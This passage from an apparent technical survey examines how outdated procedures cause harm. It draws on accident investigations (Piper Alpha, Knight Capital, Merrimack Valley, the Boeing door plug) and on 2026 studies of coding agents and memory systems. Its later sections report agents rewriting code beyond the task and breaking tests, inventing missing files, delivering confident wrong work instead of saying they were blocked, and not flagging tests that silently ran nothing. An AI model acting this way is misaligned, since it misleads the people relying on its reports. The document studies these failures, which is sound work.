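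Two measures reduce this weakness. Under management of change, engineers already list the facts a modification will alter, and that list can supply new preconditions. A version check can also catch some unforeseen changes, because it detects any edit to the record it covers. A team could let an action proceed if neither the version nor the conditions have changed, and have someone review it if the version has changed in a way the conditions do not account for. This would cause more interruptions than a condition check alone, so it suits actions that are hard to undo. Neither measure would have helped at Flixborough, where nobody knew the bypass's safe pressure.

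Delay is a weaker objection to simple checks. In the PostgreSQL test, a conditional write took a median of 0.19 milliseconds, which is negligible beside the seconds a model takes to reply. Starting again after a failed check takes longer. Fikes and colleagues rejected replanning after every step because it required too much computation. Their computer took about three minutes to prepare a four-step plan. Today's agents may lose a long stretch of model time when a write fails. *CoAgent* (2026) therefore proposes repairing the affected part of an agent's work when several agents conflict, instead of making them wait or start again.

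A rejection can also show the agent what has changed. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes STORM, a system that gives each file a version number and rejects writes based on an old version. When it rejects a write, it sends the agent the current file, the changes since the agent last read it, and a list of any other files the agent relied on that have since changed. It also briefly reserves the file for that agent, so that two agents do not keep invalidating each other's work.

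Reading the tank's technical record takes a moment, but sending someone to inspect the wall before each daily fill would be hard to justify. Inspecting it after each period of maintenance would find most new connections with far less work.

Some checks change the system they test. An agent that opens the tank's inlet to see whether the valve works lets liquid in, and one that runs a program's tests may write to a live database. Terraform's older refresh command overwrites the state file without displaying the updates. HashiCorp's *Manage resource drift* recommends a refresh-only plan instead, which shows the differences first. StateWise similarly uses only read-only checks for observable facts. When an intrusive test is the only option, it should be done before the system goes into service, as the strength test that Nypro never did at Flixborough should have been.

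### Which superseded instructions a check catches

Checking the system is most valuable when the system has changed and nobody has revised the text. A version check then confirms that revision 7 is the latest procedure, but testing its limit against the system exposes the change. The same test works if revision 8 exists and the agent has retrieved an old copy, because it does not depend on which copy the agent has. It would not reveal other differences between the revisions, such as a new step for the vapour line, unless those had their own preconditions.

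A temporary instruction that has lapsed is harder to detect by checking the system. If the procedure allows filling to 75% only while the neighbouring tank is out of service, the agent can check whether that tank is back. If the author recorded the figure without the reason, the agent can test only the limit itself. When the system changes between reading and acting, a check helps only if it is part of the action or comes immediately before it. For a fill that takes an hour, the agent also needs to repeat the check during the work, since a conditional write checks the conditions only when the valve opens.

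Checking the system can only test instructions that rest on facts about it. Inspecting the software will not reveal that a manager has withdrawn a rule such as "get two signatures before a release", although a current register of rules would. A check can also mislead an agent, as when it prefers the existing code and undoes a team's new decision to use logging. And when a tank reading disagrees with the procedure, the procedure may still be right and the gauge or the record wrong.

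## Are changes recorded reliably enough to depend on?

Management of change and versioning both depend on somebody recording the change. If an organisation records nearly every change, its agents can trust the documents, but if it misses many, they need to check the system themselves, which takes extra work.

Official accident investigations provide the most detailed evidence on how records fail. The four accidents below happened on an oil platform, at a stockbroker, in a gas network and at an aircraft factory. The important facts in each are what had changed, where the record of the change was, and what information reached the person or program that acted.

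### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, leaking gas exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform that Occidental operated in the North Sea. The explosion and the fires that followed killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry, which reported in 1990.

The platform had two pumps, A and B, for condensate, a liquid that separates from natural gas. Earlier that day, the crew had shut down pump A for maintenance. Contractors had also removed its pressure safety valve for a routine test and closed the open pipe with a blind flange, a metal plate bolted over the end. They did not refit the valve before their shift ended.

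The platform recorded this in its permits to work, forms that authorise a job and show its current state. The valve and the pump maintenance had separate permits, and neither referred to the other. When the contractors stopped for the day, their supervisor returned the valve permit to be suspended until the morning. Staff kept suspended permits in the safety office, not the control room, and the day shift did not mention the valve to the night shift.

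Shortly before 10 pm pump B stopped, and the operators could not restart it. They knew that pump A was out of service for maintenance that had not begun, so returning it to use looked safe. Cullen concluded that they did not know about the missing valve, and that condensate escaped at the flange when they began to restart pump A. He had to infer this, because the operators most directly involved had died.

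Occidental had a written permit procedure, but Cullen found that people on the platform routinely did not follow it. For example, supervisors would leave a permit on the control-room desk instead of going through it with the operator in charge.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker whose software sent customers' orders to the exchanges automatically. On 1 August 2012 the software made millions of unwanted trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the causes in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

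The faulty code belonged to an old function called Power Peg, which split a customer's order into smaller ones and counted the shares traded so that it could stop when the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

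In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to each order, that had once switched on Power Peg, an old function Knight meant to delete at the same time. A technician copied the new code to the eight servers in stages but missed one. Knight had no written deployment procedure for this system, although other groups in the company did, and nobody checked the technician's work.

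On the morning of 1 August, customers' orders arrived with the flag set to "yes". Seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a counter. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. The instruction was correct, but the flag's meaning had changed and one server still used the old meaning.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Once the losses began, the technology team removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made things worse, because the flag then started Power Peg on those servers too.

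### Merrimack Valley

On 13 September 2018, high-pressure gas entered a low-pressure network in the Merrimack Valley, Massachusetts. The resulting fires and explosions killed one person, sent 22 to hospital and damaged 131 buildings. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport and pipeline accidents, describes the cause in *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019).

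The network belonged to Columbia Gas of Massachusetts, a subsidiary of NiSource. The network's regulator stations reduced the gas pressure from about 75 pounds per square inch to about 0.5, the pressure that household appliances use. Each regulator had a sensing line, a small pipe that let it respond to the pressure in the main. If that pressure fell, the regulator opened further.

Columbia Gas was replacing a cast-iron main with a plastic one. Crews laid the new main in 2016 but left the sensing lines of one station, at Winthrop Avenue, attached to the old main. This caused no trouble while gas could flow between the two mains. On the day of the accident, a crew half a mile away closed and cut a bypass pipe to take the old main out of service. The pressure in the old main fell, so the regulators opened fully.

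Information about sensing lines was in at least six kinds of record, including maps, a database and books in technicians' vehicles. In October 2016 a construction leader wrote in an e-mail that the lines would eventually move to the new pipe, but the employee who received it had left the company by the time of the accident. A contract inspector later said that he and the construction leader had agreed to discuss the move once the project was further along. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone wrote a work order to move the lines.

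The crew followed a detailed work package that did not mention sensing lines. According to the inspector, they knew that the lines had to move before the old main went out of service. If that is right, they had the information, but no step in their instructions required the lines to be moved before they cut the pipe.

Columbia Gas managers signed the project's review forms three times between March 2016 and December 2017. The department that looked after the regulators did not sign them, and its signature was optional. A 2015 company notice had warned that an interrupted sensing line could lead to a "catastrophic event", but its precautions applied only to digging within 25 feet of a regulator station. The NTSB found in its *Merrimack Valley Presentation* that the reviews failed to detect the missing work order.

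### The Boeing door plug

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737-9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The aircraft landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening in the fuselage where a door could go. Four bolts should have stopped it from sliding upwards out of its fittings, but they were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft, according to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025).

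In September 2023, at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, somebody removed the bolts from a door plug and opened it so that workers from a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, could replace five faulty rivets. The next day somebody closed the plug without putting the bolts back. The NTSB could not establish who opened or closed it.

Boeing required a removal record whenever anyone disturbed a part that inspectors had already accepted. The record would have listed the steps for refitting the bolts and the inspections that had to follow. Nobody created one, although employees mentioned the work in other messages. On 17 September someone wrote in a system for tracking delays that "a removal needs to [be] written first" if the job required one. The next morning another entry read "door is being opened by mechanic". On the evening of 19 September, employees discussing the cabin interior exchanged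 a photograph of the closed plug that showed three of the four bolt positions, all empty.

On 20 September a quality inspector gave the final approval for covering the area with insulation. She checked that the rivet paperwork was complete but did not look at the aircraft. Nobody had recorded the removal of the bolts, so the paperwork gave her no reason to check them.

The same job had earlier produced the opposite error, a record of work that nobody had done. On 6 September a contract mechanic confused the aircraft with another and recorded that the rivets had been replaced. Boeing's inspectors noticed the same day that somebody had only painted over the old rivets.

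Boeing had a procedure for recording removals, but its complexity made it easy to bypass. The instruction on removals was more than 50 pages long, linked to several others, and listed more cases where a record was unnecessary than where one was required. The employee who usually opened door plugs was on leave. None of the door-team members on duty had ever opened one, although those the NTSB interviewed had all created removal records for other work.

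### What each approach would have caught

| Accident | Management of change | Version check | Stopping when something does not fit | Checking the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piper Alpha | Yes, if restarting the pump required closing every permit that affected it | Only if the two permits were linked | No, the operators had no sign of the missing valve | Yes, if somebody inspected the pump's connected pipework before the restart |
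| Knight Capital | Yes, with a second person to check all eight servers | Yes, by comparing the code on each server with the release | Yes, if staff treated the e-mails as a reason not to start trading | Yes, by comparing shares traded with shares ordered |
| Merrimack Valley | Probably, if the regulator department reviewed the plan | No, the crew had the current work package | Only if the crew paused before cutting the bypass | Only if somebody traced what was attached to the old main |
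| Boeing door plug | Yes, but somebody bypassed the existing procedure | No, there was no newer document to find | No, the inspector's paperwork was complete | Yes, until interior panels covered the plug |

The SEC wrote that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have averted Knight's losses. The NTSB found that NiSource did not use management of change for maintenance and construction work on its pipelines, and that using it could have dealt with the problem. Both judgements were made afterwards, when it was obvious which detail mattered. A reviewer at Columbia Gas would still have had to think of the sensing lines, and the engineer who planned the work had completed training on them.

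A version check would not have helped at Merrimack Valley or Boeing, because the latest document was incomplete. The newest document may even be less accurate than an old one. A supervisor at Columbia Gas told the NTSB that employees still used old record books they were no longer supposed to have. He had sometimes found them "more current than the new drawings", which left out details such as valves. An agent that always preferred the latest drawing would have missed those details.

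A version check would have worked at Knight, because a program could compare the software file on each server with the release. The check would have had to cover the running servers, because the company's code library already held the new code and checking only the library would have revealed no problem.

The right check of the system could have caught all four errors. The Merrimack Valley crew said they had confirmed normal pressure throughout the network before they removed the bypass. The reading was correct, but the crew could not have used it to predict what would happen next, because the regulators were still sensing pressure in the old main. Pausing after closing the valves might have helped, because the pressure in the old main would have started to fall while the crew could still reopen the valves.

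After the door-plug accident, Boeing and Spirit designed changes that would make missing bolts visible, so an inspector would not need a removal record to tell that somebody had opened the plug. Lanyards would leave the removed bolts hanging in view, and workers could not fit the interior panels until two additional retaining devices were engaged. Boeing was still working on certification in May 2025. A software team could similarly have a migration script leave a marker in the live system and require agents to read the marker before they act.

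### How often the failures recur

Of these investigations, the NTSB's into Boeing comes closest to counting failures in a change procedure. Between 2018 and 2023, 16 regulatory compliance issues involved Boeing's instruction on removing parts. Boeing disclosed nine of them and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) raised seven. Employees filed 35 internal reports about the instruction between January 2019 and April 2024. Boeing substantially revised it 11 times in ten years and sent staff 12 alerts about it over four years, yet workers continued to remove parts without the required records.

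The NTSB's pipeline report also lists seven earlier accidents since 1969 in which high-pressure gas entered low-pressure lines. Most had other causes, such as a bulldozer hitting a regulator station or water entering one. But the 1977 accident in El Paso, Texas, was nearly identical to the one in Merrimack Valley. Workers in El Paso were replacing a cast-iron main and isolated the section that contained the sensing lines.

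Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million to outdated information in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise. Knight changed the system involved, but according to the SEC it did not consider more broadly whether it could prevent erroneous orders, and it had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data.

None of these counts is a failure rate. Sixteen compliance issues could be a small or large share of Boeing's removals, depending on how many removals took place and how many violations nobody found. Investigators also look mostly at cases that ended badly, so they usually don't examine a case where somebody opens a door plug without a record but refits the bolts correctly.

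Boeing's records contain 62 openings or removals of door plugs on 28 aircraft since 2018, but they cannot show how many others went unrecorded. Most of the openings recorded at Renton were before 2021. Only one aircraft there had a recorded opening in 2021, two in 2022, and four in 2023 before the accident aircraft. Workers may have opened fewer plugs in those years, as production had fallen sharply, or they may have recorded fewer of the openings. After the accident, airlines inspected nearly all of the other 737-9s and found every bolt in place. It is therefore unlikely that many aircraft were flying without bolts, but the inspections could not detect plugs that somebody had opened and closed properly without a record.

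### The record in software

Researchers can measure this more easily in software, because Git keeps the history of both the code and the instruction file that agents read. Git almost always has a record of a code change, but it is uncertain whether anyone also updated the instruction file to reflect it.

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, carried out the survey behind the figure of 23.0% that Xu and Wu cite. They took DOCER, a program that looks for outdated references in README files, and ran it unchanged on 612 instruction files from 356 public repositories. It works as follows:

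1. It extracts everything in the current instruction file that looks like the name of a function, file or other part of the code.
2. It searches for each name in the code as it was when somebody first added the instruction file.
3. It searches for the same name in the current code.
4. It flags a name as stale if the first search finds it and the second does not. If neither search finds it, the program discards it.

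Of 18,048 names that existed at the start, 230 (1.27%) had disappeared from the code. They were spread over 82 repositories (23.0%), most of which had only one or two missing names. One instruction file, for example, still referred to runDAGs, a function that developers had apparently renamed when they rewrote the user interface.

One of the researchers checked 50 of the flagged names by hand and found that 32 were genuine, 12 were false alarms and 6 were unclear. The false alarms were mostly ordinary English words that had once appeared somewhere in the code. The program also misses names added to the instruction file later. Treude and Baltes therefore regard the 23.0% as a sign that existing tools can find the problem, not as a precise estimate of how common it is.

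*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* is larger and follows the files over time, covering 41,090 references to files and folders in 3,346 open-source projects. About 5% pointed to something a program could not find. From a sample reviewed by hand, the researchers estimated that 2.2% were real errors, compared with 3.5% in the projects' README files. Slightly more than half of the errors in the instruction files were there from the start, such as references to folders that nobody ever created.

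The study also followed 44,732 references that were correct when written, for a median of 1.7 months. In that time, 1,151 (2.6%) became stale because the file or folder disappeared. Developers or their agents had corrected or removed 706 of these by the end, 61% of them in the same commit as the code change. So the text and the code changed together for about 37% of the stale references. Another 39% were still there at the end, typically two months after the path had disappeared.

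The 37% is the closest figure this field has to a measured success rate for management of change, and it is low. The files are mostly accurate anyway because paths seldom change. A project with nine such references, the median in the study, would gain about one stale reference a year at the observed rate. Agents would encounter stale references much more often in a project that is being reorganised.

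### Files that nobody edits

Studies differ on how often teams edit their instruction files at all. Xu and Wu cite a count of company repositories in which 73.8% of the files were never edited. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* reports 38%. It also cites a census of popular GitHub repositories in which about 20% of sets of instructions were never edited.

The type of project may explain part of the difference, since popular open-source projects have many contributors who can notice an error. The age of the files also matters, because a two-month-old file has had little time to need an edit. Outdated references tend to stay once the first chance to correct them has passed, and a project with an unedited file has missed every such chance. This tendency is a better reason for concern than any of the three figures.

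By contrast, some rules about the code's structure were already broken on the day they were written. The study tested 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others, and confirmed this for 33 of them (18%). In 26 of those 33 cases, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first instruction file. In one project, the file told agents not to use a library called MUI because the team was removing it. The code used MUI in 132 places when that rule was written and in 74 by the end of the study.

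Better recording would not fix this kind of mismatch, because no change went unrecorded. The rule describes the code that the team wants, and older code does not follow it yet. A note beside the rule saying so would help, but the study found that most files have no such note.

Both studies also measure only what a program can look up, such as whether a folder is missing. Their methods would not detect a changed timeout or safe limit, and they do not cover changes made outside Git, such as the update that missed Knight's eighth server. Their error rates are therefore not a reliable guide to the accuracy of the instructions that could do the most harm.

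### What would settle the question

A convincing answer would compare the rate of unrecorded change before and after an organisation introduces a control. Auditors would have to inspect the system to measure that rate, because unrecorded changes don't appear in a count of change records. In a plant, they could choose equipment at random, compare it with the drawings and look for a record of each difference. If they found 50 changes and 10 had no record, the rate would be 20%. They would repeat the audit a year after the plant introduced the control. They would also audit similar plants that had not yet adopted it, since staff may keep better records simply because auditors are visiting.

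Companies sometimes do most of the work needed to find out how often their records are wrong, but don't calculate the rate. After the Merrimack Valley accident, NiSource located and mapped the sensing lines at all 2,072 of its low-pressure regulator runs. A count of the lines that were missing from the earlier records, or drawn in the wrong place, would have been valuable. After the door-plug accident, Boeing chose six indicators of quality and safety with the FAA, including hours of rework and jobs left unfinished when an aircraft leaves the factory. None of them counts parts that workers removed without a record, so they cannot directly show whether the revised procedure is working.

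Regulators also need to keep old records long enough to make the comparison. The FAA normally destroyed its enforcement records five years after closing a case. Its inspectors recorded 68 alleged violations at Renton in the year before the accident, but none named the instruction on removals. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA keep these records longer and make recurring problems easier to trace.

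A software trial would be much cheaper. Researchers could randomly assign projects to use a check that holds back any commit that deletes or renames something the instruction file mentions, then measure how far the share of references corrected in the same commit rises above 37%. They would also need to read a sample of the other instructions by hand and count how often developers wrongly marked a change as needing no update, because the check could improve the file paths without making the rest of the text more accurate.

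How reliably changes must reach the procedures depends on how much harm an error would do. Suppose a site changes 20 safe limits a year and 95% of the changes reach the procedures. One procedure a year would then contain a wrong limit, and an agent that used it to fill a tank every day would repeat the error until somebody noticed. A 5% failure rate may be acceptable for folder names, since an agent that can't find a folder can look elsewhere. That rate is too high for safe limits, so the agent would still have to check the limit before each fill.

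## Do agents notice the mismatch, and does noticing change what they do?

Checking the tank's limit before each fill makes an agent safer only if the agent acts on what it finds. If the technical record says 65% and its procedure says 75%, the agent has to notice the difference and then not carry out the step. In 2026 researchers tested whether agents do these two things, mostly with coding agents and personal assistants, and found that agents often noticed a mismatch but followed the outdated text anyway.

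### Reporting the conflict and following the file

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and the existing code consistently used another. In one project, for example, the file asked for print while every module used logging. Each of the 16 kinds of convention appeared in both directions across the projects, so a model's general preference for logging could not explain the results. The agent had to add a feature, which meant choosing between the two conventions four or five times. The request did not mention the conventions.

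Claude Code ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI on GPT-6 Sol. Each agent worked on every project four times, twice with an extra sentence of instruction and twice without it, for a total of 320 runs. A script classified the new code. A separate model recorded whether each reply mentioned a conflict, without being told which agent wrote the reply or under which condition.

Without the extra sentence, 90.1% of the choices matched the outdated file and 4.2% matched the code. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 final replies, yet 86.2% of its choices in those runs followed the file. In one reply, the agent wrote that four modules "still use logging, pathlib, str.format() and absolute imports", contrary to CLAUDE.md. The word "still" suggests that the agent thought the code had not yet been updated to match the file.

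Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 replies. In 60 runs it followed the file without comment. In the other 20 it also rewrote existing modules to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. Xu and Wu restored the projects' original tests, which failed in 17 of these 20 runs. In one, the agent had replaced a data type called Column with plain text constants, and the tests could no longer import it.

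Claude Code did not always follow the file. On two kinds of convention, money and configuration, it did so in fewer than half of its choices. Xu and Wu do not explain why. The model may be less likely to follow a rule when breaking with the code would change what the program does, not just how it looks, but the experiment did not test this.

### The one-sentence fix

The extra sentence went into the user's own instruction file, which the agent loads in every project. The sentence was an instruction to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" whenever documentation and code disagree, and to list the inconsistencies in the final reply. With it, 91.4% of choices matched the code (94.4% for Claude Code and 88.3% for Codex CLI). Both agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs, and Codex CLI stopped rewriting modules. The share of runs that passed the tests rose from 89.4% to 100%.

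Xu and Wu attribute the behaviour to the instruction hierarchy, in which the file ranks as an instruction and the code only as tool output. They therefore predicted that agents would follow the file even after noticing the conflict, and that a sentence that also ranked as an instruction would reverse the outcome. Both predictions held. The emphatic preface that Claude Code puts before the file was not necessary for the behaviour, since Codex CLI has no such preface and followed the file even more often.

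The experiment is stronger evidence for the fix than for the explanation. An agent might also follow the file because its lines are worded as commands, or because the agent takes them for the team's latest decision. These reasons lead to the same two predictions, since an explicit order to follow the code would override them too. Researchers could separate the explanations by moving the outdated lines, with the same wording, into a document that the agent opens during the task. If agents then followed the code, the rank of the channel would be the likely reason they had followed the file.

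The sentence also combined a request to list inconsistencies with an instruction about which source to prefer. The request alone might have been enough to stop Codex CLI from rewriting modules. And because the file was the outdated source in all 40 projects, the results do not show what problems the sentence would cause for a team whose file is right.

### A wrong standard compared with no standard

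Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) had reported the same pattern two months earlier in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, without determining its cause. They gave agents a written engineering standard and working code that contradicted it. For example, the standard required money in whole cents, while the code used floating-point division. In all 39 trials, the agents followed the standard on every decision where the two conflicted.

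The agents could have followed the standard only because it described better practice, so the researchers swapped the better and worse practices. The agents still followed the standard, which now called for worse practices such as storing money as floating-point numbers and leaving time zones out of timestamps. This conflicts with Claude Code's behaviour in Xu and Wu's money tasks. The models and tasks differed, so the reason is unclear.

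A further comparison measured what a wrong standard costs. The code always demonstrated the better practice, and the researchers counted how often agents used it:

| What the agent had | Decisions that used the better practice |
|---|---|
| Code and a standard that agreed with it | 100% |
| Code only | 33% |
| Code and a standard that demanded the worse practice | 0% |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an outdated conventions file is better than leaving it in place. But deletion achieves little by itself, since agents that had only the code to go by chose the better practice just 33% of the time. Xu and Wu's agents followed the code in nine choices out of ten, but only after they were explicitly instructed to.

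The same team also tested whether agents stop when they cannot do a task properly. They withheld every fact a task required and counted how often the agent reported that it was blocked. In Claude Code, Opus reported this in all 8 trials, Fable in 6 of 8, Sonnet in 2 of 8 and Haiku in 1 of 8. Haiku invented the missing file in 3 of its trials. GPT-5 in Codex CLI (8 trials) and GLM-5.2 in an agent called opencode (6 trials) never reported being blocked and delivered confident but wrong work each time.

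These samples are small, but the range from always stopping to never stopping matters for any procedure that relies on agents to stop. A plant manager could not assume that one model would behave like another. The test was also easier than the tank case would be, because a missing file is easier to notice than a wrong number.

### Three outdated lines from real projects

The conflicts in these experiments were artificial. For *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, researchers took three outdated lines from the instruction files of active projects, each of which had been correct until developers moved something:

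- In pyflow, a tool for analysing Python programs, the line gives a command for running a group of tests. The tests moved to another folder in July 2026.
- In aghub, the line is a step in a procedure for adding a component, and it names a folder that has since moved.
- In cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models, the line gives the location of a file that has since moved.

The researchers planted small bugs in the three projects and asked Claude Code to fix them, using Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The agent received only a bug report. For each of the 22 tasks, the researchers left the line as it was, corrected it or removed it, and they repeated each combination five to seven times, for a total of 732 runs. The table shows how many runs used the old path:

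| Outdated line | Left in place | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| pyflow: test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| aghub: procedure | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| cog: file location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The results differ between projects largely because of the tasks. Every pyflow fix ended with running tests, so the agent needed the command. In aghub, agents used the old folder in 39 of 40 runs when the bug report was vague, but in only 16 of 40 when the report named the faulty function. No task in cog required the file that had moved, so the zero there does not mean agents doubted the outdated line.

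In aghub, some agents went to the old folder even after the researchers had removed the line, because the structure of the code led them to guess that location. Correcting the line was therefore better than deleting it. Mohammadi and colleagues similarly found that agents did far better with a correct standard than with none.

The pyflow command failed but appeared to succeed. The old folder no longer existed, so the test program ran no tests and ended with an error. The agents had passed its output through a second program to shorten it, so the shell reported that program's success instead of the error. In 64 of the 80 runs, at least one such call ran no tests, and Claude Code did not flag any of these calls as an error. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check after the fix tested nothing.

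In all three conditions, the agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run, so someone who looked only at the finished code would not have found the problem. Sonnet used about 7.8 tool calls per pyflow run with the outdated line and 5.8 with the corrected one, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

In 130 of the 133 runs that used an old path, the agent then found the current one, usually by searching the project and typically within two more calls. It told the user about the outdated line in only 21 of them. Whether Sonnet reported the problem depended on when it ran into it. In one set of 20 runs, it usually discovered that the test folder was missing while checking its own fix, and it mentioned this in 17 of them. In another 20, it discovered this earlier, while reproducing the bug, and never mentioned it.

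No agent proposed correcting the line, and none edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. Their task was to fix a bug. In 22 of its 120 aghub runs, Haiku pointed out other outdated passages in its final report, often adding that it had left them alone because they were outside the task. This is reasonable for a narrow request, but the next agent will read the same wrong line. Xu and Wu's sentence suggests that agents report such things when asked, though nobody has tried it on outdated paths.

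The researchers propose some safeguards but did not test them. The harness could flag nonexistent paths in an instruction file. The shell could pass on an error from any program in a chain, and the agent could treat "no tests ran" as a failure. An agent that works around a missing path could also propose the one-line correction in its final reply.

### Changes that nobody announces

A missing folder eventually gives itself away. A personal assistant may get a much weaker sign that its memory is out of date. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested this with 400 invented chat histories. Each history contains an old statement by the user and a later one that undermines it without contradicting it openly, among many unrelated conversations. The researchers distinguish two types of conflict:

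- In Type I, both statements concern the same fact. The user says they live in Seattle, and later mentions setting up utilities in a new flat in Portland.
- In Type II, a change in one fact undermines another. The user says they cycle to work every day, and later mentions a broken leg.

For each history, the researchers give the system three prompts, which they call probes. In the cycling case, the first is a direct question about whether the user still cycles to work. The second is a request for a maintenance plan for a bicycle in daily use, which assumes the old fact is still true. The third is a request for a weekly commuting plan that mentions neither cycling nor the injury. A system can pass the first by recognising the change, the second by rejecting the false assumption, and the third by applying the new fact unprompted.

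These are some of the results, in per cent of answers that passed. LightMem and CUPMem are memory systems running on GPT-4o-mini, and the other rows are models that received the history directly:

| System | Type I: recognise | Type I: reject | Type I: apply | Type II: recognise | Type II: reject | Type II: apply | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 | 0 | 11 | 9.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
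| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 2 | 29 | 9 | 2 | 17 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 | 4 | 39 | 42 | 3.5 | 23 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 30 | 71 | 69 | 14 | 55 | 55.2 |
| LightMem | 52.5 | 1 | 23.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMem | 91 | 78 | 32 | 89 | 75 | 43 | 68.0 |

The best plain model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, recognised 92% of Type I changes when asked directly, but applied only 71% of them. When the question assumed the old fact, it rejected the assumption in just 30% of cases. This probe is the closest to a superseded instruction, because "Fill the tank to 75%" also assumes that 75% is safe. A model that can correctly answer a question about the limit may still carry out the step.

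LightMem often failed even when retrieval worked. On the third probe, it retrieved the newer evidence in 67.8% of cases and still failed in 78.6% of those. When it stored a new statement, its search found the outdated one 60.5% of the time, but it flagged only 3.3% of those old entries for an update. The old and new facts then both stayed in memory, with nothing to show which was current.

The right answer to some of the scenarios is debatable. In one Type II example, a user who has settled into life in Portland later mentions a bark scorpion in their boot and relentless dry heat, and the assistant is supposed to infer that they have moved away. A person on holiday in Arizona could say the same, so a careful assistant might ask first. Language models wrote the scenarios, and human experts reviewed them. A model also graded the answers, and its grades matched those of human graders 95.8% of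 the time.

### How CUPMem revises a memory

CUPMem, which Chao and colleagues published with the benchmark, settles such conflicts when new information arrives, before anyone asks a question. It sorts memories into a fixed scheme of domains, such as health or daily routine, with more specific slots inside each. In the cycling case it works as follows:

1. After the conversation about the broken leg, it extracts possible changes in the user's circumstances, here a new physical limitation.
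2. It gathers older memories that the change might affect. These come from the same slot, from slots that could depend on it, such as the daily commute, and in limited number from the rest of the memory.
3. A language model judges each of these memories. It can keep one as it is, mark it as stale, replace it with a new value, or mark the current value as unknown.
4. When a question arrives, the system bases its answer on active memories only. It treats stale ones as history, and where the current value is unknown it does not fall back on the old one.
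5. If the question assumes something stale, such as daily cycling, the system blocks the assumption and rebuilds the user's current situation from the active memories.

CUPMem raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0% with the same underlying model, GPT-4o-mini. Most of the gain was in recognising changes and rejecting false assumptions. It applied the new facts in only 32% of Type I cases and 43% of Type II cases, less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro did with no memory system.

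The second step depends on the fixed scheme. The search for affected memories can find the commute because somebody included daily routines in the scheme and the model can infer that an injury affects them. For the tank, a designer would need to include slots for fill levels, batch sizes and deliveries. Chao and colleagues call CUPMem a prototype and note that it handles only the kinds of fact its scheme covers. They tested only single changes, not a series of updates or a gradual drift.

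### Results with newer models

Newer models do better on STALE, although differences in method make the scores hard to compare. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) ran all 400 scenarios on GPT-5.6 Luna with its reasoning switched off. The model answered 69.8% correctly when its context held the most recent part of the history, up to a fixed limit. It scored similarly on the three probes, with 71.5% for recognising a change, 67.5% for rejecting a false assumption and 70.5% for applying the new fact. The weakness that stood out in May had almost disappeared in this test, but *HEAMS* used its own prompts and a different model as grader.

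The same model did worse when it used a memory system instead of the full context, with four such systems scoring between 36% and 57%. Memory systems are cheaper because they use under 7,000 tokens (word fragments) per question, compared with about 238,000 for the full context. But a short extract can leave out the remark that would have revealed the change.

*When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) explains why checking a draft answer often fails to catch an outdated assumption. Suppose a user has moved from Seattle to Austin and asks for weekend ideas. The draft may suggest outings that suit Seattle without naming the city, so a checker that reviews it statement by statement will find nothing false. In the paper's tests, such checkers caught between 44% and 100% of outdated assumptions when the question mentioned them, but only 6% to 38% in open requests.

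Their system therefore works in the opposite direction, listing what has changed about the user and testing the whole draft against each change. With Claude Sonnet 5 writing the drafts, this raised the STALE score from 68.6% for their previous version to 73.6%. A control with the same evidence and the same number of model calls reached 69.2%, so most of the gain came from checking the changes rather than the extra computation. An agent could check the tank's delivery order in the same way, starting from the changed limit.

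*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Type II scenarios to an agent that leaves a team, misses some changes and returns. Its system compares the agent's old notes with what happened while it was away and restores only the notes that still hold. With Gemini 3 Flash, the system scored 88.8%, against 70.3% for the best alternative tested. With a Qwen3.5 model, it scored 52.3%, against 30.0%.

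Xiong and colleagues also ran CUPMem with a Qwen3.5 model on a smaller set of these cases. It scored 80.6% overall and applied the new fact in 75.0% of cases, compared with 43% in the original run with GPT-4o-mini. The earlier poor result may have been due as much to the model as to the method. CUPMem used about two million tokens per case, roughly nine times as many as the simpler methods.

### When agents do follow the newer record

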